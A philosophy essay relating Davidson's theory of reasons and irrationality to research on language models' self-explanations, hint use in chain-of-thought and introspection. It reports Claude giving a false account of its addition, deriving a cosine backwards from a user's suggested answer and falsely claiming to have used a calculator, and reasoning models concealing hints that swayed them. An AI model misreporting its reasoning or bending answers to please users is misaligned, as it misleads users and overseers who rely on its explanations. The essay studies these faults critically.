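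### Causes that are not reasons

Davidson's account of irrationality also depends on inner causes. In his simplest example, a young man very much wishes he had well-shaped calves, and the wish causes him to believe he does. Because the belief is pleasant, the wish gives him a motive for holding it, but the wish is not evidence that the belief is true. Davidson thinks that in many cases of irrationality, as in this one, a mental state causes another mental state, or an action, without being a reason for it.

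His account of weakness of will is more complicated. A man finds a branch lying on a path in a park and throws it into a hedge so that nobody will trip. On the tram home, he realises that it may stick out of the hedge and hurt someone. He judges that, all things considered, it is not worth going back, but he gets off the tram and goes back anyway. His action makes some sense, because he wants to remove the danger. But he also accepts the principle that he should do what he judges best overall. His desire to move the branch makes him ignore this principle, although the desire is not a reason to reject it. He had already weighed that desire in reaching his judgment, and it then made him act against the judgment.

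The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a comparison Davidson uses to explain how one mental state can cause another without being a reason for it. If I grow a beautiful flower because I want you to enter my garden, my desire causes you to want a closer look, but it is not your reason for wanting one. This isn't puzzling, because the cause is in one mind and the effect is in another. Davidson suggests that a single mind can have parts related in the same way, each fairly coherent in itself, though he does not think of these parts as little people.

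Davidson insists that a causal connection can be irrational only if both the cause and the effect have contents, so tracing causes inside a system is not enough to find irrationality. If a faulty memory chip makes a computer print a wrong number, the error is not irrational, because the fault is not a thought. Even a mental cause that is not a reason for its effect may involve no irrationality. Humming a tune can help someone remember a name, although the tune is no evidence about what the name is. To call a causal connection irrational, we have to know what the states are about and whether one should have supported the other.

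### Choosing among interpretations

If causes determine which reason someone acted on, we should be able to learn something about their thinking from knowing the causes. This seems to conflict with Davidson's claim that understanding a device's program need not reveal what the device thinks.

One way to reconcile the two is to have an interpreter first make sense of what you say and do, and conclude that you have two motives for poisoning Charles. Facts about your brain then show which motive was active. On this view, we can use the workings to choose among existing interpretations, but not to produce one.

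Telling whether you acted from mercy or malice is harder than it sounds, because the record of your brain does not label the motives. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the inner state that has causes and effects, from its content, what it represents. An inspection traces vehicles, so to name your reason, somebody must also have found out which vehicle carries which content, perhaps by studying you on occasions when you had only one of the motives.

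A common criticism of Davidson's theory of mind, which the Stanford entry calls perhaps the most serious, raises a worry about this separation. If strict laws cover the state that moved your hand only under a physical description, it is hard to see why it mattered that the state was also a wish to be merciful. Davidson answers that events cause one another however we describe them. This fits the separation, since we find the event by inspection and identify the motive by interpretation. But it doesn't satisfy critics, who think the wish should have moved your hand because of what it was a wish for.

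The claim that a machine's workings cannot supply an interpretation is easier to test, because researchers sometimes look inside one and find a method that nobody had guessed from its answers.

### How Claude says it adds

Researchers at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by two parallel paths, one estimating the total and the other finding its last digit. When they asked the model how it had got 95, its answer described the school method of adding the last digits and carrying the 1. They also traced the sum in that conversation, and found the same two paths and no sign of carrying.

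The state that combines a final 6 with a final 9 affects the model's answers. It is also active when the model completes a reference to volume 36 of a journal whose first volume appeared in 1960, where the model has to work out that the year is 1995. When the researchers replaced this state with the one for two final 9s, the model wrote 1998.

Claude's explanation justifies its answer well, because anyone who follows the steps will see that 95 is right. But the steps are not why Claude said 95, so Davidson's distinction between justifying an action and explaining it applies even to a sum. Anthropic's researchers suggest that the model learned to explain sums from explanations in its training text, and that training separately adjusted its weights in a way that made it good at adding.

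The answer is not irrational, since it is correct and the two paths are a sensible way to reach it. The mistake is in the model's account of itself. The steps inside the model may not even be reasons, just as a woman who catches a ball has a reason to catch it but not for each small movement of her wrist.

The example also shows that inspecting a system's workings can suggest a new interpretation as well as help choose among existing ones. The correct answer fits both methods, and Claude's own words favour the wrong one, so the idea of the right one came from the inspection. The researchers still had to interpret what they found, since labelling a state "the sum is near 92" assigns it a meaning. Williams and colleagues argue that a sharp contrast between studying behaviour and studying mechanisms is misleading, because researchers often use unusual cases and patterns of error to work out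 which mechanism to look for.

### Working backwards from an answer

In another experiment, the researchers gave the same Claude model a problem that required multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5. The model cannot calculate this cosine directly. The user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. In its written solution, the model gave the cosine as 0.8, which times 5 is 4.

The researchers found a path inside the model to the figure 0.8 from two numbers, the suggested answer of 4 and the 5 that the model was about to multiply by. Suppressing the states for either number made 0.8 less likely. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model changed its written solution to reach the new one. When they ran the same test with the square root of 0.64, which the model can calculate, it got 0.8 whatever the user suggested.

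When the user suggested no answer, Claude wrote that it had found the cosine with a calculator, although it had none. The researchers saw no calculation inside the model and concluded that it was probably guessing, though their method can miss one. They also admit that they chose these problems with a clear idea of what they would find, and that they could not trace why the model paid attention to the user's answer when there was one.

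It may have been reasonable for Claude to accept the user's answer, since people who work something out by hand are often right. But it could not reasonably treat 0.8 as independent support for 4, because it had derived the 0.8 from the 4. If Claude believed its solution, it resembled the young man whose wish produced his belief, because its belief about the cosine did not come from evidence about the cosine. But perhaps Claude only wrote the solution down without believing it. A student who adjusts a laboratory measurement to match the textbook is being dishonest, but need not be irrational. The path inside the model shows where the 0.8 came from, but not whether Claude believed it.

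Much of this was visible without inspecting the model's workings, since changing the suggestion changed the solution. The inspection also showed how the suggestion affected the solution. This makes it less likely that the model had done a real calculation and then altered the result to please the user, but it does not rule that out, because the method could have missed such a calculation.

### Hints that go unmentioned

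Since 2024, developers have trained many models to write out their reasoning at length before they answer. To test whether this reasoning mentions what influenced the answer, researchers ask the same question with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours option C. If the model switches to C when given the hint, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

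In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) reports the results of an influential 2025 study of this kind by Chen and colleagues. Young also repeats their test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions, six kinds of hint and 41,832 runs. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) compare ordinary models with models trained to reason.

| Study | Model | Share of influenced answers that acknowledged the hint |
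|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% |
| Chen and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | 39% |
| Chua and Evans | DeepSeek-R1 | 59% |
| Chua and Evans | DeepSeek's model without reasoning training | 7% |
| Young | Seed-1.6-Flash (lowest of 12) | 39.7% |
| Young | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale (highest of 12) | 89.9% |

The measured rate at which models acknowledge hints depends heavily on the test, as the two figures for DeepSeek-R1 show. It also depends on the kind of hint. In Young's experiments, models acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency only 35.5 per cent of the time. The method of counting also affects the result, since three ways of classifying the same 10,276 answers influenced by hints gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

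Young also searched for certain keywords and found acknowledgements of the hints in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. He concludes that models recognise the influence of hints and then suppress it. The keyword results don't establish this, because a model can mention a hint without recognising its influence, and may leave it out of the final answer to be brief.

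These results are easy to misread as evidence about rationality, because a model that uses a hint without mentioning it may still answer sensibly, even though its account of why it chose that answer is incomplete. An expert's opinion is a good reason to choose C, and even a leaked answer key is a good guide to which answer will be marked correct.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested models on ordinary questions without planted hints and found that they sometimes argued for the same answer to two logically contradictory questions. For example, a model might say yes when asked whether the Loire is longer than the Rhine, say yes again when asked whether the Rhine is longer than the Loire, and give a plausible argument each time. If these answers express beliefs, the beliefs are incoherent, which is irrationality in Davidson's sense. We can see this without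 knowing what caused either answer, but we would learn from the workings why it happened, for example whether the model simply tends to say yes.

Reasoning that a model writes before answering may help cause the answer, unlike an explanation given afterwards. Young describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. The effect on the answer varied a lot between tasks, which suggests that the written steps helped cause the answer in some cases but made little difference in others.

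Examining a model's internal states can also reveal an influence earlier than reading its reasoning can. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes on models' internal states before the models wrote anything. These probes predicted whether a model would use a hint as accurately as another language model that read the whole reasoning text. Probes applied after the reasoning were even more accurate. But to test any such prediction, researchers must know which answers the hint influenced, which they learn by comparing what models do with and without it.

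### People who explain choices they did not make

Davidson thought that people usually know their own reasons without evidence, although they can be wrong. Psychologists have found that such mistakes happen quite easily. *Agentic Large Language Models* compares the hint experiments with 1977 work by Nisbett and Wilson, in which people confidently explained their choices with reasons that demonstrably had not caused them.

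In experiments on "choice blindness", researchers asked people to choose between photographs of faces, then secretly swapped the photographs. Many people did not notice, and explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) warns against concluding that people make up all such explanations afterwards. It cites a 2021 experiment with a brain-computer interface, in which people's reports reflected both the evidence behind their decisions and the feedback they received. It adds that someone may accurately report what they considered and still be wrong about why they decided as they did.

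If giving a false account of one's reasons showed a lack of rationality, hardly anybody would be rational. The people who defended the wrong photograph could still have had good reasons for their original choice. So Claude's false account of its addition cannot be strong evidence that it isn't rational. The comparison with people doesn't show that Claude is rational either, because we have plenty of other evidence that people have reasons.

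A system may also be able to describe a fault without being able to avoid it. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six leading models to pick out an author's work by age, then told them the right answer and asked them to explain their reasoning. The models blamed the text or the set-up only 4 times in 603 sessions, but the model that described its bias most fluently was also the most influenced by it. The models criticised themselves only after hearing the right answer, so they may have seen nothing wrong when they made the judgement. Their error therefore only superficially resembles weakness of will, in which someone knowingly acts against their own judgement.

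### Reports with the right cause

A report can also be true by luck, or because its author has learned what others usually report. *Don't Ask* (2026) adopts Comsa and Shanahan's requirement that a report counts as introspection only if the state it describes helped to cause the report. This requirement applies Davidson's causal "because" to what a system says about itself.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for this causal connection. They trained a language model, Qwen3-32B, to choose on behalf of 100 characters, each with secret preferences. The character Prometheus, for example, might have to choose between hotels that differ in noise, room size and three other respects. The researchers gave each feature a random weight between −100 and 100 and calculated the value of an option like this:

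U(x) = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + p₅x₅

Here p₁ is the weight of the first feature, and x₁ is how much of that feature the option has, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose there are only two features, noise with a weight of −100 and room size with a weight of 40. A hotel with 0.2 for noise and 0.3 for size scores −20 + 12 = −8. A hotel with 0.6 for noise and 0.9 for size scores −60 + 36 = −24, so Prometheus should choose the first. The model learned only from the correct choices and was never given the weights.

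In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model how heavily it weighed each feature. Partway through training, the model already chose well. The weights implied by its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the true weights, where 1 would be a perfect match. But the weights it reported had a correlation of only about 0.25 with those implied by its choices. After further training, the correlation between implied and true weights rose to 0.92, and the correlation between reported and implied weights rose to 0.83, though nobody had trained the model to report anything. The true weights were random, so the model could not have guessed them by common sense.

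Atkinson and colleagues then made 32 pairs of models by training both versions on new characters. In each pair, both models chose well but only one reported its weights accurately. For every model, they estimated how much each part of the newly trained material contributed to choosing and how much it contributed to reporting. They compared the two patterns using a measure that is 1 when the patterns match and 0 when they are unrelated. It averaged 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. Reporting depended most on layer 38 of the network in both groups. Choosing also depended most on layer 38 in the accurate models, but it depended most on layer 49 in the inaccurate ones.

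To check that these estimates reflected real causes, the researchers switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same amount of their normal behaviour. So their accurate reports relied on some of the same parts that produced the choices.

The measure separates groups better than individuals, because the scores overlap. Some accurate models scored low, and Atkinson and colleagues suggest that such a model might be a "correct confabulator", which gives a true report through a process unconnected with its choices. It would be like a person who poisoned Charles out of mercy and says so, but only because people usually claim mercy.

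A report caused by the internal state it describes may still fall short of self-knowledge. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever a network's activity passed a certain level. The alteration would cause the report, and the report would be true, but nothing in the system would represent its own states as its own. In tests on four models, they sometimes planted a concept directly in the models' activations and sometimes only suggested it in the text. The models often mistook a suggestion in the text for a change to their activations, even after the researchers had explained the difference. They seemed to notice that something was unusual without being able to tell what had happened inside them.

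Atkinson and colleagues' test would work even if a model reported its weights in a code that no one understood. But to find out that high scores go with true reports, they first had to check some models' reports against those models' choices.
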